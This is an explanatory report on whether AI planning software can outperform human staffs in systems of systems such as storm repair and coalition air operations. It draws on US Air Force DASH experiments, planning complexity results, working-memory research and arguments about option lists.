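# Superhuman decision-making by AI in large systems of systems

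## What is a system of systems, and what would superhuman decision-making in one mean?

A system of systems is a set of systems that have separate owners or managers and can work independently, but that together produce results none could produce alone. Examples include air traffic, power grids, supply chains and coalition military campaigns. Someone has to plan what the parts will do together, and there are usually far more possible plans than any staff can compare before it has to decide. Armed forces have therefore begun to try out machine planners, meaning any software that generates or ranks plans, from an optimiser to a language-model agent. Some of the officers who run these trials say the best software already outperforms human planners. That could mean several different things, and how much it matters depends partly on the kind of system the plan is for.

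### Maier's criteria

The usual definition of a system of systems goes back to the engineer Mark Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), which set two tests. The components must be operationally independent, meaning that each would still do useful work for its own operators if the system were taken apart. They must also be managerially independent, meaning that they actually run separately, under managers who buy and operate them at least partly for their own purposes.

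Systems of systems often have three properties besides these two. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in the systems engineering profession's online handbook, lists them as geographic distribution, emergent behaviour (results that arise only from the interaction of the parts) and evolutionary development (parts join, leave and change at different times, so the whole never reaches a final design). It calls them characteristics rather than criteria, and Maier insisted that neither distance nor complexity is a criterion. If one authority buys and commands an air defence network and removes its parts' ability to work separately, the network is an ordinary system even if it covers hundreds of square miles. A network whose radars and missile batteries keep commands of their own is a system of systems even if all of it sits on one ship.

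Repairing a power grid after a large storm is the work of a system of systems. The local distribution company owns the broken lines, another company runs the high-voltage network, and neighbouring utilities lend repair crews. The road authority clears the fallen trees, and the telephone companies need power for the masts that the crews use to communicate. These organizations meet both of Maier's tests because on an ordinary day each works without the others, and each answers to its own managers, shareholders or voters. They also have the other properties. They are scattered over a region, and the participants change from one storm to the next. The order in which neighbourhoods get their power back emerges from how the participants interact. For example, a line crew waits for a road to be cleared while the road crew waits for someone to confirm that the cable lying across it is dead.

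A multinational air operation is also a system of systems. One state sends fighters, another tankers, a third surveillance aircraft, and a fourth opens its bases. Each air force bought its aircraft for national reasons and can fly them without the coalition. Each government can restrict what its aircraft do, or bring them home. Together they can keep up a continuous presence over a distant area, which perhaps none of them could do alone. The contingents join at different dates and with different equipment, so the operation keeps changing while people are planning it.

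The two cases differ in how much central authority they have. SEBoK distinguishes four types of system of systems. In a directed one, the components can work alone but normally serve a centrally managed purpose. An acknowledged one has a recognised manager and objectives, but the components keep their own ownership and funding. In a collaborative one, the members cooperate more or less voluntarily. A virtual one has neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* places the internet, the US national airspace and combined military operations along this range. An air operation with a single agreed commander is near the directed end, and storm repair is somewhere between acknowledged and collaborative.

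A machine planner's plan can be issued as orders only where the centre has authority. Otherwise it is a proposal, and any owner can refuse its part. Maier warned that developers who overestimate their control over a system of systems may fail to design it for voluntary cooperation. A machine planner could make the same mistake by choosing an excellent joint plan that some participants will not carry out.

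### Command, courses of action and the decision cycle

Command and control, a contested military term, means setting goals for an organisation's forces or units and directing them towards those goals. *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, starts from NATO's definitions, which treat command as authority vested in an individual and control as the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of other organisations. Critics find this too hierarchical for work with allies, civilian agencies and companies, who may not accept the concept at all. Defenders reply that some tasks, nuclear deterrence above all, need certainty that subordinates will follow orders. An electricity company's storm room does the same job with weaker powers, since it can direct its own crews but can only make requests of the road authority.

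A commander or storm manager chooses between courses of action, each a candidate plan for which units do what, when and with what support. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, a US Air Force account of one of its own experiments, gives the example of re-basing aircraft. One course of action might send all the aircraft from a damaged base to a single distant airfield. Another might split them between two closer airfields, which saves fuel but needs a second ground crew. In the storm, one plan repairs the line to the hospital first, and another starts with the substation that the hospital and 40,000 homes all depend on.

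The choice is one stage of a decision cycle, the repeated sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, often called the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). A system of systems runs many of these cycles at once, at different speeds. A crew foreman completes one in minutes, a storm room in hours, and a coalition of governments perhaps in days. A machine planner works mainly on the deciding stage, so the people and equipment that carry out the other stages may take just as long as before.

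A person can be in, on, or out of this loop. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop may interrupt the machine, which otherwise acts without approval. A person out of the loop neither approves actions nor interrupts them. One operation can mix all three. Software might reroute a repair truck without notifying anybody, shift crews between districts unless the storm manager objects, and wait for a signature before it cuts power to a factory.

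These positions describe formal powers, and a person in the loop who lacks the time or knowledge to use them is effectively out of it. ARI, an American advocacy group, makes this point about weapons in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). It argues that an operator without a few seconds to think becomes a rubber stamp, and it recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for time-critical defence.

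### What "superhuman" could measure

In this report, superhuman means better than the best available people on a stated task and measure. People often use the word without stating either, and writers on AI have complained about this. Chess is an easy case, since no human can beat the best programs. Other cases are harder because the word reduces several scales to a yes or no. It is unclear, for example, whether it applies to a diagnostic program that beats three of the four radiologists tested against it, or to one that beats all four at a hundred times the cost.

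For planning, at least five measures matter:

- speed, the time from receiving the problem to offering a plan
- number of options, the count of distinct plans in that time
- average quality, for instance the share of plans that experts judge workable
- worst-case quality, or how bad the bad plans are
- success when carried out, which depends on what happens after people act on the plan

The meaning of "superhuman" also depends on who the AI is compared with. That could be one person, a recognised expert, or a whole staff with its usual tools and data.

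Software can far exceed people on some measures of decision-making and only match them on others, as a series of US Air Force experiments shows. In the series, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), military operators and planning software worked on the same simulated problems. The second experiment, DASH-2, involved matching aircraft and weapons to a list of targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or 400 times as many per minute. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports 30 times as many options as human-only teams produced, with accuracy "on par" with theirs.

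Producing more solutions can even work against quality if someone has to check them. Two of the companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley mentions one case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid. At that rate, a list of 300 would contain about 90 faulty plans. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results to reporters, said that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. Reviewers need more expertise to catch such errors than absurd ones. Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future". The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, however.

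DASH-3, in autumn 2025, gave a much better result on average quality. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that experts found 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of those people produced in about 19 minutes. The weak point is the human baseline. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, given them an hour for problems that spanned several services, and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use.

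In DASH-3, neither the software nor the people had seen the problems before, and both received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Real crises are unfamiliar too, which makes the test more realistic. But the test compares the best of several tools with the typical performance of the people. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative parts of the briefing for its software, so the 97 percent reflects the work of the people who prepared the data as well as the program. DASH-3 is decent evidence that good software can beat ordinary staff who meet a strange problem under pressure, but it does not show how the software would do against an experienced headquarters on a problem that its members know well.

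Neither experiment settles the remaining two measures. The share of viable plans is an average, so it doesn't measure how much harm the other 3 percent would have done. No one carried out the plans in the real world either. The DASH-3 scenario was a simulation, and Henley explains that organisers added airfield closures and weather delays by hand. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the framework the Air Force team uses, and Ohlund judged none of the tools ready for operational use.

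People care most about whether a decision succeeds when carried out, but this is the hardest thing to measure in a system of systems. The components change on their own schedules, and SEBoK warns that full end-to-end tests can be prohibitively expensive or impossible, so evaluators have to rely on models and data from actual operations. Black and colleagues add that theorists and practitioners lack robust measures of a decision's effectiveness when small changes can have disproportionate effects. This makes it tempting to count whatever is easy to count. The article *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* recalls the "body count" that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used to track progress in Vietnam.

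Studies with better evidence on one measure tend to test narrower tasks. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) compares a program with top human players at a board game with a great deal of hidden information. A win counts as success when carried out, but only within a game whose rules never change and whose pieces always move as directed. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, similarly argues that the superhuman speed and precision with which programs coordinated attacks in the team video game Dota 2 could matter greatly in combat, but that their particular tactics would not transfer.

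Forecasting is another partial test. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde, 2026) compared how well language models and experienced people predicted which new ventures would succeed, before anyone knew the outcome. The best models did significantly better than the people. The university's summary, NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*, seems too quick to extend this result to decision-making in general. Picking the likely winner among ventures that other people have designed and will run takes skill, but it doesn't include designing or running the venture.

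### Strategically superhuman agents

Some writers on AI risk use a much stronger notion, the strategically superhuman agent, which is an AI agent that outperforms the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Such groups include the leadership of a very good company, army or government, and the task includes both working out what to do and getting it done. An agent's resources and position therefore count. A brilliant planner sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power, so it would not qualify, and neither would one on a laptop without money or access.

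This standard is hard to meet in a system of systems, since the agent would also have to secure the cooperation of owners who can refuse. The DASH tools fall far short of it; they propose plans and have no authority. The definition also leaves open whether the human groups may use AI tools themselves. If they may, the standard rises with every advance in AI, and an agent might never meet it. If they may not, an agent could meet the standard and still lose to people who use them.

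### Where the idea came from

SEBoK traces the phrase "systems of systems" to a 1971 article by Russell Ackoff, who had mainly organisations in mind. Engineers then applied it to space systems and later to defence, where Maier found it widely used but without an agreed meaning. The question of who should make the decisions became prominent later. In 2014 the US National Academies' *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* started from the premise that people cannot analyse the quantities of data computers now give them, and explored how humans and computers might work together to make reliable and, when necessary, fast decisions. It judged such collaboration "still in its infancy" compared with what a generation of research could achieve. Military planners have since gone further, for instance with mosaic warfare, the idea of assembling a force on demand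 from many small units. The DASH experiments are part of a US programme to link the Air and Space Forces, and eventually all the services, in one network.

The argument for machine planners in such systems is that people cannot weigh enough plans in the time they have, while machines can. A further claim is that a human-AI team, in which people and a machine planner contribute to the same decision, keeps the benefits of both.

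## Why can people compare only a few of the possible plans?

Suppose a storm has damaged 12 sites on a power grid and the storm manager has eight repair crews. Any crew can take any site, so there are eight choices for each of the 12 sites. That makes 8^12, or about 69 billion, ways to assign the work. Considering them all would take about 131,000 years for a person who considered one plan a minute without stopping, and about 2.2 years for a computer that evaluated one every millisecond.

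This count ignores the order in which each crew makes its repairs, and that order determines which neighbourhoods wait longest. Including it gives about 24 trillion plans, for which the same computer would need roughly 765 years. A thirteenth site would multiply the total by 20, because the new job could go into any of 20 places in the crews' lists.

A thousand machines working in parallel could evaluate the original 69 billion plans in about 19 hours, which is too slow for a storm room. With 20 damaged sites instead of 12, they would need more than 36,000 years. So machines can't evaluate every plan either, and a machine planner's advantage over a person has to come from examining many more plans and choosing well which ones to examine.

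### How machines search without enumerating

One way to choose a good plan is to divide the problem, solve the parts, and then fix the flaws that dividing it introduced. Arif, Wang and colleagues (2018) built a planner that does this for storm repairs in *Repair and Resource Scheduling in Unbalanced Distribution Systems using Neighborhood Search*. They tested it on a simulated network with 14 damaged lines, six line crews, and four tree crews, who have to clear fallen trees before the line crews can start.

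Their planner first assigns each damaged line to a crew, using estimates of working hours, distances and the supplies a crew can carry. This splits one large routing problem into several small ones. The planner then works out the routes and the network switching together, to account for which customers each repair would reconnect. To improve the result, it removes three random damaged sites from the plan and finds the best way to put them back while keeping everything else fixed. If the new plan is better, it replaces the old one. After three failures in a row, the planner removes four sites at a time, and after three more failures it stops. This method is called neighbourhood search because each step covers only plans close to the current one.

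The whole procedure took 694 seconds. Arif and colleagues then gave its plan to a commercial solver as a starting point, and the solver took four hours to prove that no better plan existed. Without the neighbourhood search, the planner finished in 206 seconds, but its plan was 6 percent above the optimum on the measure being minimised, which was mainly the value of the electricity that customers went without, weighted by their priority. The way a planner divides the problem appears to matter a good deal, since an older method that began by dividing the damage between depots was still 21 percent above the optimum after an hour.

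Other methods discard many plans at once. In branch and bound, the planner fixes part of a plan, for example that crew A goes to the hospital line first, and calculates an upper limit on how good any completion could be. If that limit is worse than a complete plan the planner already has, the planner discards every plan that includes that part without examining each one.

A planner can also do most of its work before the disaster. *Learning Optimal Crew Dispatch for Grid Restoration Following an Earthquake* (Amani, Ardali and Kargarian, 2025) trained a neural network to build repair schedules one assignment at a time, favouring assignments that worked out well in training. On a network with 123 nodes, it produced a schedule in 13 or 14 seconds, while two commercial solvers took between half an hour and nearly four hours. On a much smaller network, its schedules were between 0.3 and 1.4 percent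 worse than the solvers'. On a network with 2,869 nodes and up to 673 damaged components, it needed at most 16 seconds, and the solvers had not finished after five hours.

These comparisons somewhat favor the learned planner. Amani and colleagues assumed that the crews sit idle until the solver finishes, and counted the delay against the solvers. In a real storm, dispatchers would send crews to the obvious faults at once, and the planner that Arif and colleagues built is designed to keep searching while the crews work. On the largest network, the only comparison is with methods that did not find the optimum, so nobody knows how far the learned schedules were from the best possible ones. *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration* (Amani and Ardali, 2026) describes a later system that reassigns crews as field reports arrive and blocks unsafe or impossible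 actions. It too has worked only on simulated storms.

People also use shortcuts instead of comparing billions of plans, and these shortcuts are often quite good. According to Arif and colleagues, utilities usually schedule repairs using a priority list and their operators' experience. Lines to critical customers come first, then the main three-phase lines, then single-phase lines and individual homes. When they simulated such a list, it cost 15 percent more than the best plan in the case with 14 damaged lines. In three other cases it cost 3, 15 and 23 percent more, and the excess was largest with the most damage. In the 14-line case, both methods restored everybody within nine hours, so the extra cost came from which customers waited and for how long.

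In this comparison, a computer rather than a dispatcher followed the list and optimised the routes. Most storm rooms cannot optimise routes so well, so the real gap may be larger. But a good dispatcher would probably depart from the list when they saw that it made no sense.

### What the complexity results prove

Complexity theory studies how fast the worst-case work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, but nobody knows how to find answers to all of them in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

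In weapon-target assignment, a planner matches weapons to targets so that the total target value expected to survive is as small as possible. This problem is NP-complete. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) credits the proof to Lloyd and Witsenhausen (1986). The problem is hard because a second weapon sent to the same target adds less than the first, so the planner can't score each match separately and add up the scores. Routing repair crews is at least as hard as NP-complete problems for a similar reason, since how soon a crew reaches one site depends on which sites it visits before.

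Classical planning asks for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. Each action has preconditions and effects. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) showed that even deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes, and most computer scientists expect its hardest problems to be harder than NP-complete ones. The result holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. Because actions can undo the effects of earlier ones, the shortest plan may be exponentially long. If actions never undo anything, the problem becomes NP-complete. Storm repair is closer to this easier case, since a repaired line normally stays repaired, while in a military campaign an opponent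 actively tries to undo what has been achieved.

Planning gets harder still when the people who carry out the plan cannot pool what they see. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies teams whose members share a goal but act only on their own observations, following instructions that a central planner wrote in advance. A crew without radio contact, for example, must respond to whatever it finds, so its instructions have to cover every sequence of observations it might make.

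The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of crews and observations. Suppose a crew chooses between two actions at the start and again after each of four hourly observations, and each observation has two possible values, such as road open or road blocked. The crew could face 31 histories of observations, and a plan has one of the two actions for each, so there are 2^31, or about two billion, possible plans. Two such crews have about 4.6 billion billion joint plans. One crew with a fifth hourly observation has about nine billion billion plans.

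Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents and a fixed number of steps, this problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could guess an answer and check it in exponential time. It is proven that no polynomial-time method can solve NEXP-complete problems. Most experts believe the same of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. A single decision-maker who always sees the true state has a problem in P, although "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of possible states, which is enormous in a large system. A single decision-maker with incomplete information has a PSPACE-complete problem. If the crews could share everything they saw at every step, the team's problem would reduce to that PSPACE-complete one, which is a mathematical reason to value communication in a system of systems. The model leaves out the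 further difficulty that arises when the owners of the parts don't share a goal.

The theorems are about finding exact answers in the hardest cases, and real problems are usually easier, so the theorems limit real planners less than they may seem to. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) warns that worst-case results may reveal very little about the average case, or about the cases likely to occur in a particular field. For example, weapon-target assignment is NP-complete, but the cases that can be solved have become much larger. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods solved cases with 80 of each exactly, and cases with 200 of each almost optimally within seconds. By 2025 Bertsimas and Paskov, in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, could handle 10,000 of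 each on a laptop.

*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports Bylander's own explanation for the gap between theory and practice, that successful planning systems rely on analysis and algorithms designed for their domain. Planners also run faster when they can settle for a good plan. In the competition problems that *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) analyses, such planners were usually several orders of magnitude faster than those that had to find the best plan. In one scheduling domain, a fast planner's schedules took at most 10 percent longer to carry out than the optimal ones, and a version tuned for quality got within 1 percent.

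An exception in that competition was the problem of restoring power by opening and closing switches, where the two kinds of planner performed about equally. In the most natural version of this problem, only one of the planners that accepted any good plan could solve more than the smaller cases. The usual rules of thumb for judging how close a situation is to the goal were almost useless in this version, because they rated the starting situation as already solved. So a planner that does well in one field may do badly in another that looks no harder.

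Some methods guarantee a limit on how far a plan can fall short of the best one, despite the worst-case results. *Scheduling Post-Disaster Repairs in Electricity Distribution Networks* (Tan, Qiu and colleagues, 2017) proves that one scheduling method never causes more than 2 − 1/m times the smallest possible total customer interruption, where m is the number of crews. For eight crews, the limit is 1.875 times. The paper also shows that a simple dispatch rule, which ranks the damaged components by importance, is equivalent to this method. A factor of almost two is a weak guarantee, but it holds for every case that fits the paper's model.

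The theorems also don't show whether the model is right. The weapon-target problem that laptops now solve quickly is usually the static version, in which the planner knows every target and probability in advance and all the weapons act at once. An exact solution to that problem can still be a poor plan if the probabilities are wrong. The theorems apply to both machines and people, however capable, so no future AI will find the exact best plan quickly in every decentralised case.

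### Working memory and the comparison of plans

Military planners often claim that the volume and speed of information now overwhelm commanders. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Support of Decision Superiority* (Johnson, 2019), a summary of a US Naval Postgraduate School project, attributes this to shorter decision cycles, more data and more systems to manage. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers assumed it and did not measure it. Psychology experiments provide better evidence, although most used much simpler tasks than planning.

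George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list of items, such as digits or words, and immediately repeated it. They could usually repeat about seven items. The limit applied to the number of items and depended much less on how much information each contained, so people could remember more by grouping items together, which Miller called chunking. For example, an officer can think of several thousand soldiers as one item, "the northern brigade".

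Nelson Cowan argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that seven was too high, because people in the older experiments could silently rehearse the list or group its items. When experimenters prevented this, for example by making people repeat an irrelevant word, most adults remembered three to five items. Working memory, which holds the information a person can keep in mind and use at once, therefore has a capacity closer to four items.

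A staff that compares three courses of action on five criteria has 15 judgements to weigh, far more than the four or so items that working memory can hold. Staffs write their judgements down, usually in a table, so working memory doesn't limit how many plans they can record, but it does limit how many interactions between the parts of a plan someone can think through at once. If moving one repair crew changes the route of a second, the supplies of a third and the switching of a substation, the planner already has about four items to keep in mind before considering any alternative.

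William Hick's *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952) measured how long people took to press the key that matched whichever of up to ten lamps lit up. Their reaction time grew roughly in proportion to log2(n + 1), where n is the number of possible lamps, so each doubling of the alternatives added about the same amount of time. More options slowed people down only gently, but Hick's participants knew which key went with which lamp and had only to identify a clear signal. A staff choosing between plans has to work out how good each one is, so its time grows at least in proportion to the number of plans. Comparing every pair takes three comparisons for three plans, 45 for ten and 44,850 for 300.

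In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed that people choose sensibly within the limits of their time, knowledge and ability to calculate, an idea he called bounded rationality. Economists had tended to model a decision-maker who knows every alternative and its consequences and picks the best. In Simon's account, people set a standard for what is good enough, examine alternatives one after another and accept the first that meets it. If none does, they lower the standard. He called this satisficing, and AI researchers have since used the word for planners that stop at a good plan.

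With 69 billion plans to choose from, any practical planner, human or machine, has to satisfice or rule out most of the plans without examining each one. Machines can test more plans than people can before they stop, but people may need fewer tests, because the first plan an experienced commander thinks of is often workable.

### Feedback and delay

Comparing plans is of little use to someone who misjudges their consequences. John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) tested this with the beer distribution game, a supply-chain board game that researchers now also give to AI agents. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more from the next stage up, except the factory, which decides how much to brew. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive. The players may not talk to each other, and only the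 retailer sees what customers buy. Each week the team pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case it owes to a customer.

Customer demand starts at four cases a week, rises to eight in week 5 and stays there for the rest of the game. Nothing else happens, but the players typically run out of beer, order far too much and then sit on huge stocks. The swings grow larger with each stage further from the customer. Sterman analysed 11 teams, whose average cost was $2,028. The lowest cost he could reach in simulation with a simple ordering rule was $204, about a tenth as much.

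The players' main error was paying too little attention to beer they had already ordered. Sterman estimated that they gave it only about a third as much weight as beer in their own stock. They ordered more because nothing had arrived, and then everything arrived at once. Afterwards, many blamed wild swings in customer demand that had never occurred. The ban on talking makes the game harder than managing most real supply chains, but players could track their own outstanding orders without anyone's help.

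The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people manage larger simulations. In one experiment from *The Logic of Failure*, participants had almost unlimited power over Tanaland, a simulated region in East Africa. They typically improved medical care and the food supply. The results were good at first, but then the population grew faster than the harvests, and famine followed. In another experiment, 48 people each governed a small town called Lohhausen for ten simulated years. The more successful mayors made more decisions, asked more often why things happened and tested their assumptions. The less successful ones tended to jump from one problem to the next, or to concentrate on one that they could handle.

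*How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* (Grisogono, 2020) reviews this line of research and reports that about 90 percent of participants in such simulated worlds failed in the longer run, usually after some quick early wins. Those who failed settled on an explanation too soon when faced with uncertainty, then defended the course of action that followed from it even when the evidence contradicted them. Each attempt to fix a side effect produced others. The roughly 10 percent who succeeded built a model of what caused what, used surprises to revise it and tolerated ambiguity for longer.

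Grisogono attributes the difficulty partly to the problems and partly to how people think. The members of a complex adaptive system change their behaviour in response to events and to each other. In such a system, an effect has several causes, small changes can have large results, and methods that used to work may fail because others have adapted to them. The stakeholders may also disagree about the goals. People tend to look for a single cause and to assume that trends will continue at their present rate.

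Knowing the right behaviour doesn't seem to help much. Grisogono reports that audiences can easily tell which list of behaviours leads to success and which to failure, but that about 90 percent of the same people would show the unsuccessful behaviours in the simulation. She favours an explanation from Dörner's group, which is that people need to feel certain and competent. Surprises and failures weaken both feelings, and when the feelings get too weak, people start to look for reassurance instead of information. Training helps somewhat, but it takes a lot of practice.

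The 90 percent figure deserves some caution because it summarises work with simulations that researchers designed to have hidden pitfalls. Some participants may also have failed because the program was unfamiliar, whereas a utility's storm manager has seen storms before and has colleagues to consult. Still, people also fail at the beer game, which is far simpler than Tanaland. This suggests that delay and feedback can cause trouble even without much complexity.

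Machine planners could fail in the same way. Most of the mayors and governors had a wrong idea of how their world worked, and comparing more plans with the same wrong idea would hardly have helped them. An optimiser can search much more thoroughly, but if its model leaves out population growth, its plan would still lead to starvation in Tanaland.

### How staffs share the load

Organisations cope with the limits of individuals by dividing the work. A military headquarters has sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and communications. A storm room may have separate teams for damage assessment, crew dispatch, switching and supplies. Each section or team works through far more detail than one person could hold in mind, and gives the commander or storm manager a short summary. The staff does what Miller called chunking when, for example, it reduces what may be several hundred entries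 in a logistics database to "fuel for three days".

The sections then have to coordinate. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that if everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five people form ten pairs, and 50 people form 1,225. A hierarchy avoids most of this. If everyone except the person at the top reports to one superior, 50 people need only 49 lines of reporting. American emergency services, whose command system many utilities also use in storms, aim for about five subordinates per supervisor.

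A hierarchy causes delay and loses detail. A dispatcher who learns that a road has flooded may have to report it upwards before the supply team hears of it, and each summary along the way may omit a fact that someone else needs. Grisogono argues that dividing an interdependent problem into parts creates more problems than it solves, because the partial solutions interact. That seems too strong for storm repair, where Arif and colleagues' planner lost only 6 percent by fixing the division of work first, then recovered the loss by revising the plan. But their planner could revise every crew's route many times within minutes. A staff that finds a conflict between its supply and dispatch plans needs another meeting, and by then the situation may have changed.

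Military staffs compare very few courses of action in detail. Under the US Army's planning procedure, staffs develop courses of action, test them against the enemy's likely responses in a war game, compare them and recommend one. Each course of action must be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others. The last condition prevents a staff from spending time on three versions of the same idea. Doctrine sets no fixed number, but staffs usually prepare two or three, and a commander short of time may order them to develop only one.

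Staffs compare only a few courses of action partly because each one takes time to war-game. Testing each of three courses of action against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses takes six games, and testing ten takes 20. Army doctrine also advises a headquarters to use no more than a third of the time available, leaving the rest for subordinate units to plan. If the operation is 24 hours away, the headquarters has eight hours. If each game took an hour, three courses of action would take six of those hours and leave two for everything else, including writing the orders. The human staff in DASH-2, who had minutes instead of hours, also produced three plans.

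## Do more options and faster choices lead to better decisions?

A machine planner can offer ten or even 300 courses of action, while a human staff usually prepares two or three. A longer list improves the decision only if someone can tell which plans are good. Choosing faster helps in some situations, but in others it means acting before useful information arrives.

### The optionality argument

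In a study of command and control for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Timothy Walton argue that armed forces should seek an "optionality advantage", meaning more available courses of action than the opponent has. A commander with more options is more likely to have one that fits the situation, and can change plans when the situation changes. The opponent has to prepare for everything the commander might do. *JADC2 May Be Built to Fight the Wrong War*, Clark and Patt's Hudson Institute critique of the US programme to link the armed services in one network, concludes that the side with more options is likely to make better and faster choices.

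Clark, Patt and Walton contrast this with forecast-centric planning, in which a staff predicts which course of action is most likely to succeed, commits to it early, and sends the units that plan does not need to other missions. This is efficient if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the units that could have carried out a different plan are elsewhere. In slides for the NDIA, an American defence industry association, Walton acknowledges that keeping options open sacrifices some efficiency and may give less precise capabilities.

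A storm manager faces the same trade-off. Suppose a storm will hit either the north or the south of a region. Crews already in the district that is hit can reconnect 10,000 homes by morning, while crews in the other district can reconnect only 4,000. Crews at a depot halfway between can reconnect 8,000 in either case. If the forecast puts the chance of a northern hit at 60 percent, sending everyone north reconnects 7,600 homes on average, so the central depot is better. At 70 percent, sending everyone north reconnects 8,200 on average and is better. The two choices are equal at two-thirds. The case for flexibility therefore depends on how reliable forecasts are and how many fewer homes crews can reconnect from the depot than from the right district.

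The central depot is useful even if the manager never thinks of more than two plans. A machine planner, by contrast, mainly provides a longer list of plans to choose from. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* (2021), Clark argues for both. Commanders can combine many small, varied units in more ways than a few large ones, but staffs could not review all the resulting plans in time and would fall back on doctrine or habit, which an enemy can predict. Clark therefore wants software to generate the plans and estimate each one's chance of success.

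Some of the evidence for the military side of the argument comes from game theory. In *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) studied a game in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Suppose each side has six units to divide among three battlefields, but one side can move its units only in blocks of three. That side has to leave at least one battlefield empty. If the other side sends four units to a random battlefield and one to each of the others, it wins two battlefields at least two-thirds of the time. Grana and colleagues found that the advantage of smaller units shrinks as the forces grow, presumably because a large force can divide itself finely enough even in blocks. Smaller units were still an advantage when the forces had several capabilities whose importance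 varied by battlefield.

Clark, Patt and Harrison Schramm tried out the wider idea in three wargames, described in *Mosaic Warfare* (2020), a study by the think tank CSBA. In each game, one team commanded a conventional future force and planned by hand. The other commanded a force of roughly equal strength with many smaller units, and used software to turn its orders into plans. The second team planned faster and carried out more actions at once, but it also had more people, and the designers assumed that engineers had already solved the main technical problems. The enemy followed a script, so the games could not show whether facing more possibilities makes an opponent decide worse.

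The software in these games offered only three plans per turn, about as many as a human staff would. An account published by INFORMS (2019), the American society for operations research, describes the software as a heuristic, or set of rules of thumb, not a true AI. Players accepted most of its plans without much question. If they disliked all three, they had to change their orders and run the software again, because the rules did not let them write their own plan. The teams seem to have gained time mainly because the software drafted the plans, so the games are weak evidence for the value of having many options.

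### What is a longer list worth?

A simple model can separate the effect of having more plans from the effect of judging them well. It assumes that the plans' true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Someone who draws three plans at random and can identify the best will get one that is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With 90 plans, the best will average about 2.47 standard deviations above the mean.

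In practice, nobody sees the true values. Let r be the correlation between judged and true values, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgement. A plan that looks one standard deviation better than average is expected to be only r standard deviations better. The expected gain from choosing the plan that looks best is therefore r times the expected value of the best plan. Choosing among 90 plans judged at r = 0.3 yields an expected gain of 0.74 standard deviations, slightly less than the 0.76 from choosing among three plans judged at r = 0.9.

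| Number of plans | Expected value of the best | Gain at r = 0.9 | Gain at r = 0.3 | r needed to match three plans judged at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 90 | 2.47 | 2.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.97 | 0.23 |

Each additional plan adds less than the one before, whereas doubling r always doubles the gain. So once a staff has a reasonable number of plans, improving its judgement usually helps more than adding plans.

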